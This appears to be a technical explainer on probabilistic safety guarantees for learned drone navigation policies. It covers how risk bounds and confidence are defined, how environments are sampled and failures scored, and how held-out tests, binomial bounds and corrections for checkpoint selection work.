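# Probabilistic safety guarantees for learned drone navigation in unseen environments

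## What a probabilistic safety guarantee for a flying robot says

A probabilistic safety guarantee for a flying robot is an upper limit on the chance that the robot fails, usually by hitting something, in an environment it has never encountered. The limit comes with a second number, the confidence that it is true. Such guarantees suit small drones because many now fly by a learned *policy*, a controller that maps sensor readings to flight commands or manoeuvres. The policy is typically a neural network, and nobody can tell from its weights which rooms or forests it will crash in.

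A drone that has crossed a thousand simulated obstacle courses may still fail on a new one, since the obstacles may be arranged in a way that makes the policy turn the wrong way. But if the new course comes from the same source as the old ones, the results of the thousand flights can support a statistical claim about how often such flights fail. In *PAC-Bayes Control*, Majumdar, Farid and Sonar (2020) computed a guarantee of this kind for the Parrot Swing, a 75-gram cross between a quadrotor and an aeroplane. Using 1,000 simulated courses, they found with 99% confidence that the Swing would succeed on at least 88.6% of new courses on average. Princeton University's *Machine learning guarantees robots’ performance in unknown territory* gives the figure as 88.4% and describes the real test, in a 60-foot corridor dotted with cardboard cylinders. The Swing got through in 18 of 20 flights. That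 agrees with the guarantee, but twenty flights are a weak check, because a drone that fails on a quarter of all courses would still get through at least 18 of 20 about 9% of the time.

### From image to command

A vision-based policy works in a short loop. The camera takes a colour image or a depth image, in which each pixel records a distance. The network combines the image with a few numbers about the drone's motion and outputs a command. The drone moves, and the camera takes the next image from a slightly different place.

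The inputs and commands differ from one system to the next. In *MAD*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) use a depth image of only 18 by 32 pixels, plus nine numbers for the drone's velocity, its tilt and the velocity that would take it towards the target. Their policy outputs a desired acceleration, which other software converts into an attitude and a thrust. The policy in *QuadAgent* (2026) runs 30 times a second and carries a memory from one step to the next. In *Simple but Stable, Fast and Safe*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) go straight from the depth image to thrust and rotation rates. In *Probably Approximately Correct Vision-Based Planning using Motion Primitives*, Veer and Majumdar (2020) have the network choose whole manoeuvres. It scores 25 ready-made ones, the drone flies the highest-scoring one, and the network then scores them all again.

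In every version, each command determines what the camera sees next. A small early error can therefore lead the drone to a viewpoint unlike any in its training data. This makes a low error rate on single images poor evidence that a whole flight will be safe, so a useful guarantee must cover whole flights.

An engineer who wants to prove something about such a flight usually has no obstacle map to start from. Conventional drones estimate their position, build a map, plan a path through it and track the path. Zhang and colleagues object that the handovers between these stages add delay and let errors accumulate. Li and colleagues add that position estimates drift and maps become uncertain at high speed, and that a small drone has little computing power for this work. But Zhang and colleagues also point out that a purely end-to-end policy, which skips the map, has no built-in representation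 of which space is occupied, visible or unknown, so its failures are hard to diagnose. As a compromise, the network in their own system learns to predict a local map during training.

A hand-written model of the uncertainty is usually missing too. Robust control, which designs controllers to withstand disturbances, needs an explicit description of what may go wrong. Majumdar and colleagues say that engineers can often get this description from measurements for the robot's dynamics and sensors, but they call it unrealistic for the surroundings, since it would have to cover all possible obstacle geometries. Assuming instead that the robot can always make an emergency stop or fly in a holding circle makes it extremely cautious, and assuming wide gaps between obstacles is rarely realistic.

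### Environments, cost and risk

Engineers have to reason from examples of the environments a robot may face. An *environment*, written E, is everything outside the robot that affects one flight, including the obstacle layout, the lighting, the wind and the starting position. The *environment distribution*, D, is the probability distribution from which the training, testing and deployment environments are assumed to come. D is usually unknown, so engineers use a sample of N environments. They assume these are *i.i.d.* (independent and identically distributed), meaning that each is drawn independently from the same D.

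In a simulator, D is defined by a program. For a wheeled robot, Majumdar and colleagues wrote one that chooses a number of cylinders between 20 and 40, then gives each a random position and a radius between 5 and 20 centimetres. Their bound does not use this knowledge of D, so the same calculation would work for a collection of scanned forests if the scans were i.i.d. A thousand courses made by slightly moving one tree in the same wood would not be independent draws from a country's woods.

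A *rollout* is one complete run of a policy π in one environment E, simulated or real. Each rollout receives a *cost* C(π; E) between 0 and 1. The simplest cost is 1 if the drone collides within a set time and 0 otherwise. For the Swing, a cost of 0 meant five seconds without a collision and then a safe landing. The basic set-up in both Princeton papers treats every source of chance as part of the environment, so the same policy in the same environment always gets the same cost. Schnitzer, Jackermeier and colleagues (2026) drop that assumption in *Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning*. They let each environment have its own success probability, estimate it from repeated rollouts, and ask how often it falls below a threshold that the user sets.

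The *risk* of a policy is the probability that it fails in a new environment from D:

R(π) = Pr[ C(π; E) = 1 ], for a random E from D

With a cost of 0 or 1, this is also the average cost over D. With other costs, the two can differ. Veer and Majumdar use 1 − t/T, where t is the moment of collision and T is 12 seconds, so a late crash has a lower cost than an early one. Their bound of 21.55% on the average cost therefore does not limit the probability of collision to 21.55%. A drone that crashed after 9.5 seconds in every flight would satisfy the bound.

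Nobody can compute R(π) directly while D is unknown. The available figure is the average cost over the sampled environments:

R̂(π) = ( C(π; E₁) + … + C(π; E_N) ) / N

The sample average can be lower than the true risk because of luck or overfitting. A policy with a risk of 5% has a 36% chance of crossing 20 independent courses without failing, but only a 0.6% chance of crossing 100. Overfitting is harder to correct. If the average is taken over the courses used for training, the policy may have fitted itself to their particulars. In an extreme case, it could recognise each of a thousand courses from the first image and fly a stored path, so it would never fail on them even though its true risk could be close to 1. A larger sample of the same kind makes a misleading average due to luck less likely, but allowing for overfitting requires either new environments or a bound that accounts for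 how closely training could have fitted the policy to the sample.

### New environments as new examples

Machine learning theorists know this gap from supervised learning, in which a program learns from labelled examples, such as photographs labelled with the objects they show, and must then label examples it has not seen. Majumdar and colleagues showed that learning to fly through new environments can be written as the same kind of problem, with the parts matched as follows.

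| Supervised learning | Learned flight |
|---|---|
| An example, such as a photograph | An environment |
| The learned function from example to label | The function from environment to complete rollout |
| The label | The path flown and the commands along it |
| The loss for a wrong label | The cost of the rollout |

In the second row, the counterpart of the image classifier is the function that takes in a whole environment and returns a whole flight. This function includes the physics of the drone and its sensor as well as the drone's neural network, which only turns a sensor reading into a command. The guarantee therefore requires no formula for the aerodynamics or the camera. Someone does have to run the policy in the sampled environments, in a simulator or on the real machine, and record the cost.

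For the same reason, N counts environments, not images. A five-second flight of the Swing at ten commands a second involves about fifty sensor readings, but these depend on one another, and the whole flight counts as one example. Once environments are treated as the examples, theorems from supervised learning carry over by substitution, and Majumdar and colleagues obtain their bound for control policies this way without a new proof. The theorems' assumptions carry over too, most importantly that the sample is i.i.d.

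### The two probabilities

Guarantees for new environments have this general form:

Pr[ R(π) ≤ ε ] ≥ 1 − δ

Here ε (epsilon) is the *risk bound* and 1 − δ (one minus delta) is the *confidence*. The guarantee is that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the sampled environments, the risk is at most ε. Schnitzer and colleagues state the same guarantee in terms of safety, which is one minus the risk, and use it to explain why such results are usually called "probably approximately correct", or PAC. "Probably" refers to the confidence 1 − δ, and "approximately" refers to the remaining risk ε.

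For the Swing, N is 1,000, δ is 0.01 and ε is 0.114, the complement of 88.6%. The risk bound concerns future flights. If it is true, then among 1,000 new courses from D the Swing will fail on no more than 114 on average. (The Swing's controller comes at random from a learned distribution over 100 candidate steering rules, so the average runs over that choice as well.)

The 99% confidence concerns the thousand courses used in the calculation. These may by chance have been unusually easy, in which case the computed limit is too low. If a hundred teams each drew their own thousand courses and repeated the whole procedure, on average at most one would compute a false limit, and that team could not tell from its own data. The 99% is the reliability of the procedure, and the success rate it gives for the Swing is 88.6%, so calling the Swing "99% safe" would be a misreading.

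A bound can be true but too loose to be useful. For example, every drone has a collision probability of at most 100%, and the field calls such a bound *vacuous*. Even a bound below 100% is often well above the actual risk, so epsilon is a poor forecast of the collision rate. With 100 environments and δ = 0.01, Majumdar and colleagues obtained a bound of 17.8% for their wheeled robot, but its collision rate across 100,000 further simulated courses was about 8.7%.

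### What the guarantee does not promise

The risk is an average over environments, so the failure rate in a particular building can be much higher or lower. A policy with a risk of 11.4% could succeed every time in most environments and fail every time in the rest. An operator who flies the drone through the same warehouse every morning may be in one of the environments where the failure rate is 100%, and the bound would still hold.

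For the same reason, the guarantee gives no protection in the worst case. It limits how common failures are, but not how bad they are, and it doesn't describe the hardest course. It also covers only the period over which the cost function is measured, which for the Swing was five seconds of flight and a landing. Even at a failure rate of 5%, a drone that makes ten trips a day to new places would fail every second day on average. Majumdar himself told Princeton University that for an unmanned aircraft in a real environment "95% probably isn't good enough".

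The guarantee does not cover environments outside D. Veer and Majumdar state that it requires training and test environments from the same distribution, and name wind gusts absent from the training data as a case they would like to handle. *ClearNav* (2026), a study of learned quadrotor flight, shows that success rates can fall outside the training distribution. Its policies succeeded about 99% of the time on held-out scenes from the training family. On a broader suite of 18 scenarios, with other obstacle counts, arena sizes, speeds and clustering, mean success was 90.3% without the paper's improvements and 97.1% with them. A success rate, like a bound on it, applies only to the distribution from which the environments were sampled. A difference between the sampled and deployed environments is called *distribution shift*.

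There are several ways to obtain a guarantee. The most direct is to test the frozen policy in held-out environments and compute a bound from the results, as Schnitzer and colleagues do. *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment* (2026) likewise seeks statistical guarantees for a neural controller over a range of operating scenarios. A second method, which includes PAC-Bayes control, computes the bound from the training environments and corrects for the policy having learned from them. Calibration provides a guarantee for the perception system, using error margins that contain the true value at a known rate. *Gaussian Mixture-Based Inverse Perception Contract for Uncertainty-Aware Robot Navigation* (2026) takes a related approach, placing regions around perceived objects and bounding how often those regions miss over i.i.d. trials. Closed-loop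 verification builds a mathematical model of the camera, controller and vehicle together and computes the chance of failure in that model. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (Peper, Miao and colleagues, 2025) adds to that calculation the probability that the model still fits when the system moves to a new environment.

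## Choosing the environments to sample and the failure to bound

All of these methods need a sample of environments and a rule for scoring flights, and their results depend on both. If an engineer counts fifty flights through one warehouse as fifty environments, or scores a late crash as a near success, even a correct formula gives a misleading bound. The engineer should therefore write down both choices before the first test flight.

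### What counts as one sample

Each independent sample is a new environment drawn from the distribution D, however many images the drone takes while flying through it. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam et al., 2026), a survey of learning robots, treats an episode of 1,000 steps as a single trial. Two flights through the same scene are not independent either, because they meet the same obstacles. If the first fails at a narrow gap, the second is more likely to fail there.

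Overlooking this can greatly inflate the apparent sample size. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) lists among its project's mistakes counting 3,200 overlapping trajectories as independent when they came from only 4 independent ones. The worst 5% of the trajectories accounted for 92.6% of the error, and they came from two short stretches of data that the project had sampled repeatedly.

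Statisticians measure the loss of information with the *design effect*. Suppose a drone makes m flights in every scene, and the outcomes of any two flights in the same scene have correlation ρ (rho). If a single outcome has variance σ², the sum of m outcomes has variance mσ² + m(m − 1)ρσ², because each of the m(m − 1) ordered pairs adds ρσ². Dividing by m² gives the variance of the scene's average:

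variance of the average = (σ² / m) × [ 1 + (m − 1)ρ ]

The part in square brackets is the design effect. It equals 1 when the flights are independent and m when all flights in a scene end the same way. Dividing the total number of flights by it gives the number of independent flights that would carry the same information.

*ClearNav*, for example, reports 2,304 test flights per policy in 288 scenes, so m is 8. With an assumed ρ of 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 7 × 0.5 = 4.5, and the 2,304 flights carry about as much information as 512 independent flights. For a measured collision rate of 2.9%, the standard error rises from 0.35 to 0.74 percentage points. Extra flights in the same scenes would barely help, because the effective number cannot exceed 288 / 0.5 = 576.

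Scenes of unequal difficulty are enough to produce a correlation of that size. If a drone collides in half of its flights in one scene out of five and never in the others, its overall collision rate is 10%. The variance of the scenes' collision rates is 0.04, the total variance is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, and ρ is their ratio, 0.44. Differences in difficulty are common in robot testing. *JustRUA* (2026), a study of robots operated by GPT-6 agents, found that layouts of the same task differed noticeably in difficulty.

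The effective number is useful for planning, but an engineer can't use 512 as N in an exact bound, because the formula assumes independent trials. One valid method is to pick one flight per scene at random and use N = 288. Another is to score each scene by the fraction of its flights that failed and apply a bound for costs between 0 and 1, again with N = 288. Both methods require the scenes to be i.i.d.

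Independence also depends on how each flight starts. *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a benchmark in which simulated industrial robots do one job after another without a reset, treats the whole run as the statistical unit because each job depends on the state left by earlier jobs. Five deliveries that a drone makes on one battery in the same gusty hour are not independent either. *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026), a method for testing controllers whose inner workings are hidden, resets the simulator before every episode and draws a new starting state and new noise. If a policy carries memory from step to step, the tester must clear that too.

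### Where the environments come from

A bound describes the population from which someone drew the environments, so the source of the environments determines what the engineer may claim.

| Source | One independent draw | Population the bound describes |
|---|---|---|
| Procedural generator | One run of the program with a new random seed | Everything the program produces, in the proportions it produces them |
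| Scanned real places | One place, chosen at random from a list | The places on the list, as simulated from scans |
| Logged flights | One past mission, or one site if missions share sites | Missions like those that operators chose to fly |

A generator is the easiest source to defend statistically because it can supply any number of i.i.d. environments, but these may not resemble the places where the drone will fly. Veer and Majumdar generated a tunnel full of cylinders with radii between 5 and 30 centimetres, random tilts and positions spread evenly over an area of 10 by 14 metres. Their bound applies to tunnels of this kind, and extending it to a forest would require a separate argument.

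The proportions of different environments matter as much as their range. Suppose a policy fails on 20% of dense courses and 1% of sparse ones. If the generator produces equal numbers of each, the risk is 10.5%. If nine courses in ten are sparse, the risk falls to 2.9%, although the policy has not changed. An engineer could lower the bound just by adding easy courses, so the specification should explain how the mix reflects the drone's intended use.

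Testers sometimes fix the proportions by quota. *Beyond Binary Success* (Snyder, Badithela and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of 100 tests split into exactly 50 with a changed object and 50 with changed lighting, where random sampling might have given 55 and 45. Quotas break the i.i.d. assumption slightly, but Snyder and colleagues consider the effect negligible when there are few categories compared with the number of tests. A quota of one test per category would not meet that condition.

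Scans capture real clutter, but they are expensive, and a large number of flights can cover only a small number of places. If a team scans 40 buildings and simulates 50 flights in each, it has 2,000 flights but only 40 draws from the population of buildings. Similarly, Gao and colleagues point out that new episodes in the same kitchen, with the same objects and cameras, do not establish that a robot will cope elsewhere. They add that when results vary mainly between sites, testing more sites may be more useful than repeating the training with new random seeds.

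A team that flies in only one building can legitimately sample starting positions and lighting conditions within it. Snyder and colleagues note that even repeated trials in a single fixed environment are valid i.i.d. samples for that environment. The bound then covers only future flights in that building. Its scope also depends on how the list of environments was compiled. If only owners of tidy warehouses volunteered them for scanning, the bound applies only to tidy warehouses. Simulator errors add a further gap between the scanned places and real flight.

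Logged flights provide real images, but only along the path that the old policy or pilot flew. A new policy that turns left where the old one turned right would see images that are not in the log. Comparing its commands with the recorded ones is a poor substitute for letting it fly. Gao and colleagues cite SIMPLER, a robot manipulation benchmark that compared six trained controllers. Low error against recorded actions correlated only weakly with success on the real robot (0.31 on average), while success in simulation correlated strongly (0.92).

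*Off-policy evaluation* tries to estimate a new policy's results from old logs. One version gives more weight to logged runs whose actions the new policy would have been more likely to take. This works only if the old policy sometimes took the actions the new one would take, and Gao and colleagues report that no off-policy evaluation method was consistently reliable across tasks in a benchmark called DOPE. It is safer to use logs as a source of conditions. An engineer can draw a past mission at random, rebuild its site, wind and launch point in a simulator, and run the new policy there. The sample will still leave out days when operators grounded the drone because of wind.

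### What counts as a failure

Collision is the simplest failure to bound, but a drone can avoid it by hovering at its starting point. In *ClearNav*'s slowest test scenario, a comparison policy from another simulator, DiffAero, collided in 2.7% of flights and reached the goal in 1.4%. The remaining flights did neither. GS and colleagues count an episode as failed if the robot misses its goal or exceeds its safety limit, so a policy can't look safe by stopping early.

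A collision also needs a geometric definition. *ClearNav* counts contact within 0.25 metres of the drone's centre, and also counts leaving the test area. Readers should know the radius used for each collision rate before comparing two of them. Reports also often leave out how they treat human help. Gao and colleagues ask testers to state the success definition, the number of permitted retries and the denominator, and to record assisted completions separately. If a safety pilot takes over a drone just before an impact, that flight should count as a failure, because dropping it from the total would hide the kind of event that the bound is about.

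The engineer must then choose between a 0-or-1 cost and a graded one. The average of a graded cost is not a collision probability. For example, if the cost is the fraction of the course left unfinished, a drone that always crashes after 80% of the course has an average cost of 0.20 but a collision probability of 1.

Even in careful work, it is easy to confuse how far a drone gets on average with how often it finishes the course. Veer and Majumdar interpret their 21.55% bound as showing that the drone will on average "get through 78.45%" of unseen courses. Because their drone always moves forward at constant speed, the bound supports a claim about how far it gets on average. But in their introduction they describe the results as successful traversal of 75–80% of environments, which is a stronger claim than a bound on this graded cost can support.

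A graded cost can yield a collision bound if every collision costs at least some fixed amount c. The average cost is then at least c times the collision probability, so:

collision probability ≤ average cost / c

If every run with a collision has a cost of at least c, the collision probability is at most the average cost divided by c. With c = 0.5 and an average cost of at most 0.10, the collision probability is at most 20%. With Veer and Majumdar's cost, a crash just before the end of a run has a cost near zero, so c is close to zero and the formula gives no useful bound.

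Graded costs are still useful during development. As Snyder and colleagues point out, a policy that completes 90% of a task and one that never moves both have a success rate of 0%. On the same real robot data, their test ranked all the policies after 1,419 trials with graded scores, while a test designed for binary scores used 1,979 and still failed to separate two of them. For a safety claim, it is better to develop the policy with a graded cost and then bound the collision cost itself. Majumdar and colleagues, for example, train neural-network policies on a smooth substitute for the collision cost, because training needs gradients, and then compute the final bound with the original cost.

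### Noise within one environment

The same policy may cross a course on Monday and crash there on Tuesday because of a gust or a noisy depth image. Write q(E) for the probability that the policy fails in environment E, taken over such noise. An engineer can then make two different demands:

- **On average:** the mean of q(E) over D is at most ε.
- **Per environment:** q(E) is at most some threshold τ (tau) in all but a fraction ε of environments.

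Suppose one policy fails 10% of the time in every environment, and another always fails in one environment out of ten and never in the rest. Both have an average risk of 10%. If the requirement is a failure rate of at most 5% in each environment, the first policy violates it everywhere and the second in only a tenth of environments. An operator who can inspect sites in advance might prefer the second policy, while a delivery company that visits each address once has no reason to prefer either.

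Majumdar and colleagues bound the average failure rate across environments. They treat the disturbance as an extra random quantity, drawn independently of the policy, and their bound keeps the same form. Schnitzer and colleagues' two-layer guarantee instead concerns the failure rate in each environment.

A bound on the average risk gives a weaker bound on the fraction of environments with a high failure rate, and vice versa. If the average risk is at most 1%, then at most 10% of environments can have a failure rate of 10% or more. Conversely, if at most 5% of environments have a failure rate above 2%, the average risk is at most 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.02 = 6.9%.

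The choice also affects how to allocate test flights. Flying once in each of many environments gives the best estimate of the average failure rate, because repeated flights in one environment add little information. Learning the failure rate in each environment, however, requires repeated flights there.

GS and colleagues handle noise level differently. For each pair of sensor and actuator noise strengths on a grid, they run a new set of episodes and compute a bound. The results show how much noise a policy can tolerate, but each bound applies only at the noise strengths used to compute it.

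### How long the flight lasts

The time or distance over which the cost counts failures is called the *horizon*. For their wheeled robot, Majumdar and colleagues use 100 steps of 0.05 seconds, or five seconds of driving. A mission usually lasts longer. If the risk per course is exactly 1% and a drone flies n independent courses, the probability of at least one collision is:

1 − (1 − 0.01)ⁿ

If the probability of failure is 1% per course, the probability of at least one failure in 100 independent courses is about 63%. Keeping the probability for the whole mission at 1% would require a risk of about 0.01% per course. If the 1% is an upper bound with 99% confidence, then 63% is an upper bound with the same confidence, because it holds whenever the first bound does.

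The formula assumes a new environment each time. A drone that always crashes in 1% of buildings and never in the others has a 63% chance of crashing at least once if it visits 100 different buildings. If it visits one randomly chosen building 100 times, the chance is only 1%, but if it crashes on one visit, it crashes on all of them.

An engineer cannot always treat a five-minute flight as sixty separate five-second flights. Each piece after the first starts at whatever speed, tilt and position the previous one ended with, and the sampled flights may never have started in such a state. Multiplying the five-second failure probability by sixty is reasonable only if the drone returns to a standard starting condition, such as a stationary hover, before each piece. Otherwise, the test flights should last as long as the real ones.

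### A checklist for the specification

The following entries are for an imaginary drone that inspects warehouse shelves.

| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| Population and method of drawing | Warehouses on the operator's register, chosen at random |
| Unit of sampling, N, and flights per unit | One warehouse; N = 300; one flight in each |
| Failure | Any contact, a pilot takeover, or not reaching the shelf in time |
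| Cost | 1 for a failure, 0 otherwise |
| Noise | New sensor noise and draughts for every flight; the bound averages over them |
| Horizon and mission | 120 seconds from a stationary hover; 20 warehouses a day |
| Risk bound and confidence | ε = 2%, 1 − δ = 99%; at most a 33% chance of a failure per day if visits are independent |

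## Testing a finished policy on held-out environments

Paccagnan, Marks and colleagues (2025), in *Pick-to-Learn for Systems and Control*, call held-out testing the test-set approach and trace it to classical hypothesis testing. It has four steps:

1. Freeze the policy.
2. Draw N new environments from D that played no part in training or in any design decision.
3. Fly the policy once in each environment and count the failures, k.
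4. Compute the risk bound ε from k, N and δ.

Freezing applies to everything that affects how the drone flies, including the speed limit, the filter that cleans up the depth image and the low-level controller that turns commands into motor speeds. If an engineer changes any of these after the test, the bound no longer applies to the modified drone.

### Inverting the binomial tail

Once the policy is frozen, each new environment is like a toss of the same biased coin, which lands on "failure" with probability R(π). If that probability were q, the chance of at most k failures in N flights would be:

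Σ (N choose i) qⁱ (1 − q)ᴺ⁻ⁱ, summed over i = 0, 1, …, k

Here "N choose i" is the number of ways to pick which i of the N flights fail. The sum shrinks as q grows, because a riskier policy is less likely to get away with so few failures. The risk bound is the value of q at which the sum has shrunk to δ:

Σ (N choose i) εⁱ (1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ⁱ = δ

If the true risk were higher than ε, a result this good would have probability below δ, so the procedure gives a false bound at most a fraction δ of the time. Statisticians call the calculation *binomial tail inversion* and its result the one-sided Clopper–Pearson bound. A spreadsheet can compute it as the 1 − δ quantile of a beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and N − k.

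The equation does not include the size of the network. A policy with ten million weights needs no more test flights than one with ten, because the weights affect the outcomes only through R(π), which the test measures directly. Size matters when a bound comes from the training environments, since a larger network can fit them in more ways. Paccagnan and colleagues note that classical bounds of that kind cover every policy the network could represent, and are often loose or vacuous as a result. Held-out environments avoid this problem because the tester draws them after training ends.

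### How many environments a test needs

If no flight fails, only the i = 0 term remains, and the equation becomes (1 − ε)ᴺ = δ. Solving for N gives:

N = ln δ / ln(1 − ε), rounded up

With δ = 0.01, a 5% bound requires 90 environments without a failure, a 1% bound requires 459, and a 0.1% bound requires 4,603. Cutting the risk bound to a tenth therefore takes about ten times as many environments. Increasing confidence takes far fewer additional environments. Going from 99% to 99.9% confidence in a 1% bound raises the number from 459 to 688.

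When some flights fail, calculating the bound requires the full binomial sum. Suppose a policy fails in 5 of 1,000 environments, a measured rate of 0.5%. If its true risk were 1%, it would have a 6.6% chance of failing in 5 or fewer, which is too likely to rule out a 1% risk with 99% confidence. That chance falls to 1% at a risk of 1.31%, which is the 99% upper bound on the policy's risk.

A test that allows no failures needs the fewest environments, but it rejects many good policies. The following plans all establish a 1% bound on the failure rate with 99% confidence.

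| Failures tolerated | Environments needed | Chance of passing if the true risk is 0.1% | Chance of passing if the true risk is 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 459 | 63% | 10% |
| 1 | 662 | 86% | 16% |
| 3 | 1,001 | 98% | 26% |
| 5 | 1,307 | 99.8% | 36% |

A policy whose true risk is half the limit will probably fail each of these tests, so an engineer who expects a risk of 0.5% should plan a much longer test or accept a weaker bound. The imaginary warehouse drone has a similar problem, because its specification requires a 2% bound from 300 warehouses. With no failures the bound is 1.52%, but a single failure raises it to 2.19%. Testing in thirty more warehouses would keep the bound within 2% even with one failure.

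### A quadrotor with 20 clean flights

The policy in *Quadrotor Navigation using Reinforcement Learning with Privileged Information* (Lee, Rathod and colleagues, 2025) shows how much the formula depends on where the flights took place. The policy is a network that turns depth images, a target and the drone's motion into a thrust and a heading. Lee, Rathod and colleagues trained it in worlds that contained only spheres, cylinders and boxes. Maps of the shortest travel time to the goal, available during training but not in flight, helped the network learn to turn and fly around large walls.

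The policy reached its goal in 86% of 1,350 simulated trials. Lee and colleagues count a trial as a success only if the drone arrives within a time limit without colliding, so the other 14% includes drones that got stuck. If every trial were an independent draw from D, these roughly 189 failures would imply, with 99% confidence, that the probability of failure is at most about 16%.

However, the trials took place in only 11 scenarios, with different start and goal positions in each. In one of them, a maze-like mine, every planner in the comparison failed most of the time. If each scenario had the same number of trials, and the correlation were 0.44 as in the earlier example of scenes of unequal difficulty, the 1,350 trials would provide about as much information as 25 independent ones. The 86% is a good estimate of performance in these 11 scenarios but a much less reliable guide to a twelfth,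 especially since the scenarios came from an existing test suite and were not a random sample of places.

Lee and colleagues then flew the real drone outdoors 20 times without a crash, covering 589 metres in total at up to 4 metres per second. If those flights were independent draws from D, the two-sided 95% interval for the probability of a collision-free flight would start at 83.2%, because 0.832²⁰ = 0.025. The one-sided bound with 99% confidence would rule out only collision risks above 20.6%, or about one flight in five.

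The flights were probably not fully independent either. Fifteen took place in one outdoor arena and five under one stand of trees. If the outcome depended entirely on the site, the 20 flights would count as only two independent samples, and the 95% interval would start at 15.8%. The effective number is probably between two and 20, since the speeds and routes varied. To the team's credit, their table lists all the outdoor flights, not just the successful ones. But the real flights do not confirm the 86%, because avoiding a crash is an easier standard than reaching the goal in time.

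### Bounds for graded costs

Binomial tail inversion applies to failures that either happen or do not. Vincent, Feldman and Schwager (2024), in *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts*, collect matching bounds for graded costs, such as flight time or energy use. All of them use N i.i.d. rollouts of a fixed policy, and none depends on how complicated the robot or the simulator is. They cover four quantities:

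- **Failure probability** is the risk as defined for a cost of 0 or 1. The bound is the Clopper–Pearson bound, which no other method can improve on without adding artificial randomness.
- **Value at risk** at level τ (tau) is the cost that a fraction τ of rollouts do not exceed.
- **Expected cost** is the average over all possible rollouts.
- **Conditional value at risk** at level τ is the average cost of the worst fraction 1 − τ of rollouts.

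To bound the value at risk, the tester sorts the N costs from lowest to highest and takes the k-th. This cost is too low only if at least k of the rollouts fell below the true value at risk. Each rollout does so with probability at most τ, so the tester again uses the binomial distribution, picking the smallest k for which the chance of k or more such rollouts is at most δ. With N = 100, τ = 0.7 and δ = 0.2, the bound is the 75th lowest cost. With τ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the tester needs at least 459 rollouts, and with exactly 459 the bound is the highest cost observed. If the slowest of 459 flights took 80 seconds, the tester can be 99% confident that at least 99% of new flights will take no longer.

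The two averages are harder to bound, because a very rare and very expensive rollout could be missing from the sample and still raise the average. For these two bounds, Vincent and colleagues therefore also need to know the highest possible cost. They compute a margin g:

g = √( ln(1/δ) / (2N) )

For the expected cost, they replace the costs of the lowest-cost fraction g of the rollouts with the highest possible cost, then average all the costs. For the conditional value at risk, they average only the highest fraction 1 − τ of the altered costs.

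This protection makes the bound much looser. If a tester treated 5 crashes in 1,000 flights as a graded cost, g would be 0.048 and the bound would be 5.3%, four times the 1.31% from the binomial formula. Bounding conditional value at risk takes even more data. At τ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, it needs at least 23,026 rollouts to improve on the known maximum, compared with 459 for value at risk.

The same effect determines which of two ways of handling repeated flights in a scene gives the tighter bound. Suppose there are 288 i.i.d. scenes with eight flights each and an overall collision rate of 2.9%, as in *ClearNav*. Averaging the eight flights in each scene and bounding the mean gives an upper bound of 11.8% on the collision rate with 99% confidence. Keeping one random flight per scene discards seven-eighths of the flights, but it would leave about eight collisions in 288 flights and give a tighter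 bound of 5.9%.

Vincent and colleagues checked their bounds on three simulated robots, Half Cheetah, Ant and Swimmer. For each robot, they fixed a sequence of commands and estimated the true values from 10,000 rollouts. They then computed each bound 1,000 times, using 100 new rollouts each time, with δ = 0.2 and τ = 0.7. Every type of bound held in at least 80% of the repetitions, as guaranteed. The bounds on value at risk and failure probability were close to the true values, but the bounds on the two averages were loose.

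These experiments check the arithmetic more than they test the method on difficult robots. The runs lasted about 20 time steps, used no camera, and varied only in their starting state. The result should still apply to vision-based drones, because the proofs don't use the robot's structure. The assumption that the simulator exactly reproduces the real randomness is weaker, since Vincent and colleagues say it never quite holds.

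### Choosing the best of many checkpoints

Training produces *checkpoints*, versions of the network saved at different times. If a team flies 20 of them in the same 459 environments and keeps one that never failed, the 1% bound no longer has 99% confidence, because each checkpoint had a chance to pass by luck. If all 20 had a risk just above 1% and each flew in its own 459 environments, the chance that at least one would pass is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%.

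In *Risk Verification of Stochastic Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, Cleaveland, Lindemann and colleagues (2022) apply their method to a small racing car and an underwater vehicle. They present choosing the least risky of several controllers as one use of the method. Vincent and colleagues object that such a choice needs a correction, which Cleaveland and colleagues do not mention. Vincent and colleagues demonstrate the effect of omitting it with a simulated robot hand that had to turn over an egg of uncertain density and friction. They tested 20 plans with 30 rollouts each and picked the plan with the lowest bound on its value at risk. Over 500 repetitions, the uncorrected bound fell short of the intended 80% confidence, while the corrected bound met it.

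The simplest correction, named after the mathematician Carlo Bonferroni, divides δ by the number of candidates m. The chance that any of the m bounds is false is then at most m × δ/m = δ, so the bound on the chosen candidate is safe too. With 20 checkpoints and δ = 0.01, each one needs a bound at δ = 0.0005. The 459 failure-free environments become:

N = ln 0.0005 / ln 0.99 ≈ 757

Vincent and colleagues also use the Šidák correction, which is slightly less strict and would need one fewer environment here. It requires a separate set of environments for each checkpoint, whereas the Bonferroni correction also works when all checkpoints are tested in the same environments.

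The correction grows slowly with the number of checkpoints, and even 1,000 checkpoints would need only 1,146 environments. But every checkpoint has to fly in every environment, so testing 20 checkpoints in 757 environments takes 15,140 rollouts. Choosing a checkpoint first and testing it afterwards usually takes fewer rollouts. A team could compare the 20 checkpoints in 100 environments, then fly only the best one in 459 new environments. This takes 559 environments and 2,459 rollouts, and needs no correction. If the comparison picks the wrong checkpoint, the team ends up with a worse policy, but the bound is still valid.

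### Stopping when the results look good

The binomial formula assumes that the tester chose N before the first flight. GS and colleagues publish a table of the episodes needed for a 5% bound with 90% confidence: 45 with no failures, 77 with one, 105 with two and 132 with three. Each row is correct for a tester who fixed the number of episodes in advance. But they also suggest that testers save effort by adding episodes only while certification still looks possible, which the formula does not cover.

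Suppose a tester runs 45 episodes, extends the test to 77 after a failure, then to 105 and 132 if necessary, and stops at the first pass. A policy with a true risk of 5% has a 9.9% chance of passing at the first stage. The later stages add 4.6%, 3.1% and 2.3%, for a total of about 20%, so the tester would claim 90% confidence but have only about 80%. Stopping early to reject a policy is harmless, so a tester who requires 459 flights without a failure can stop at the first crash.

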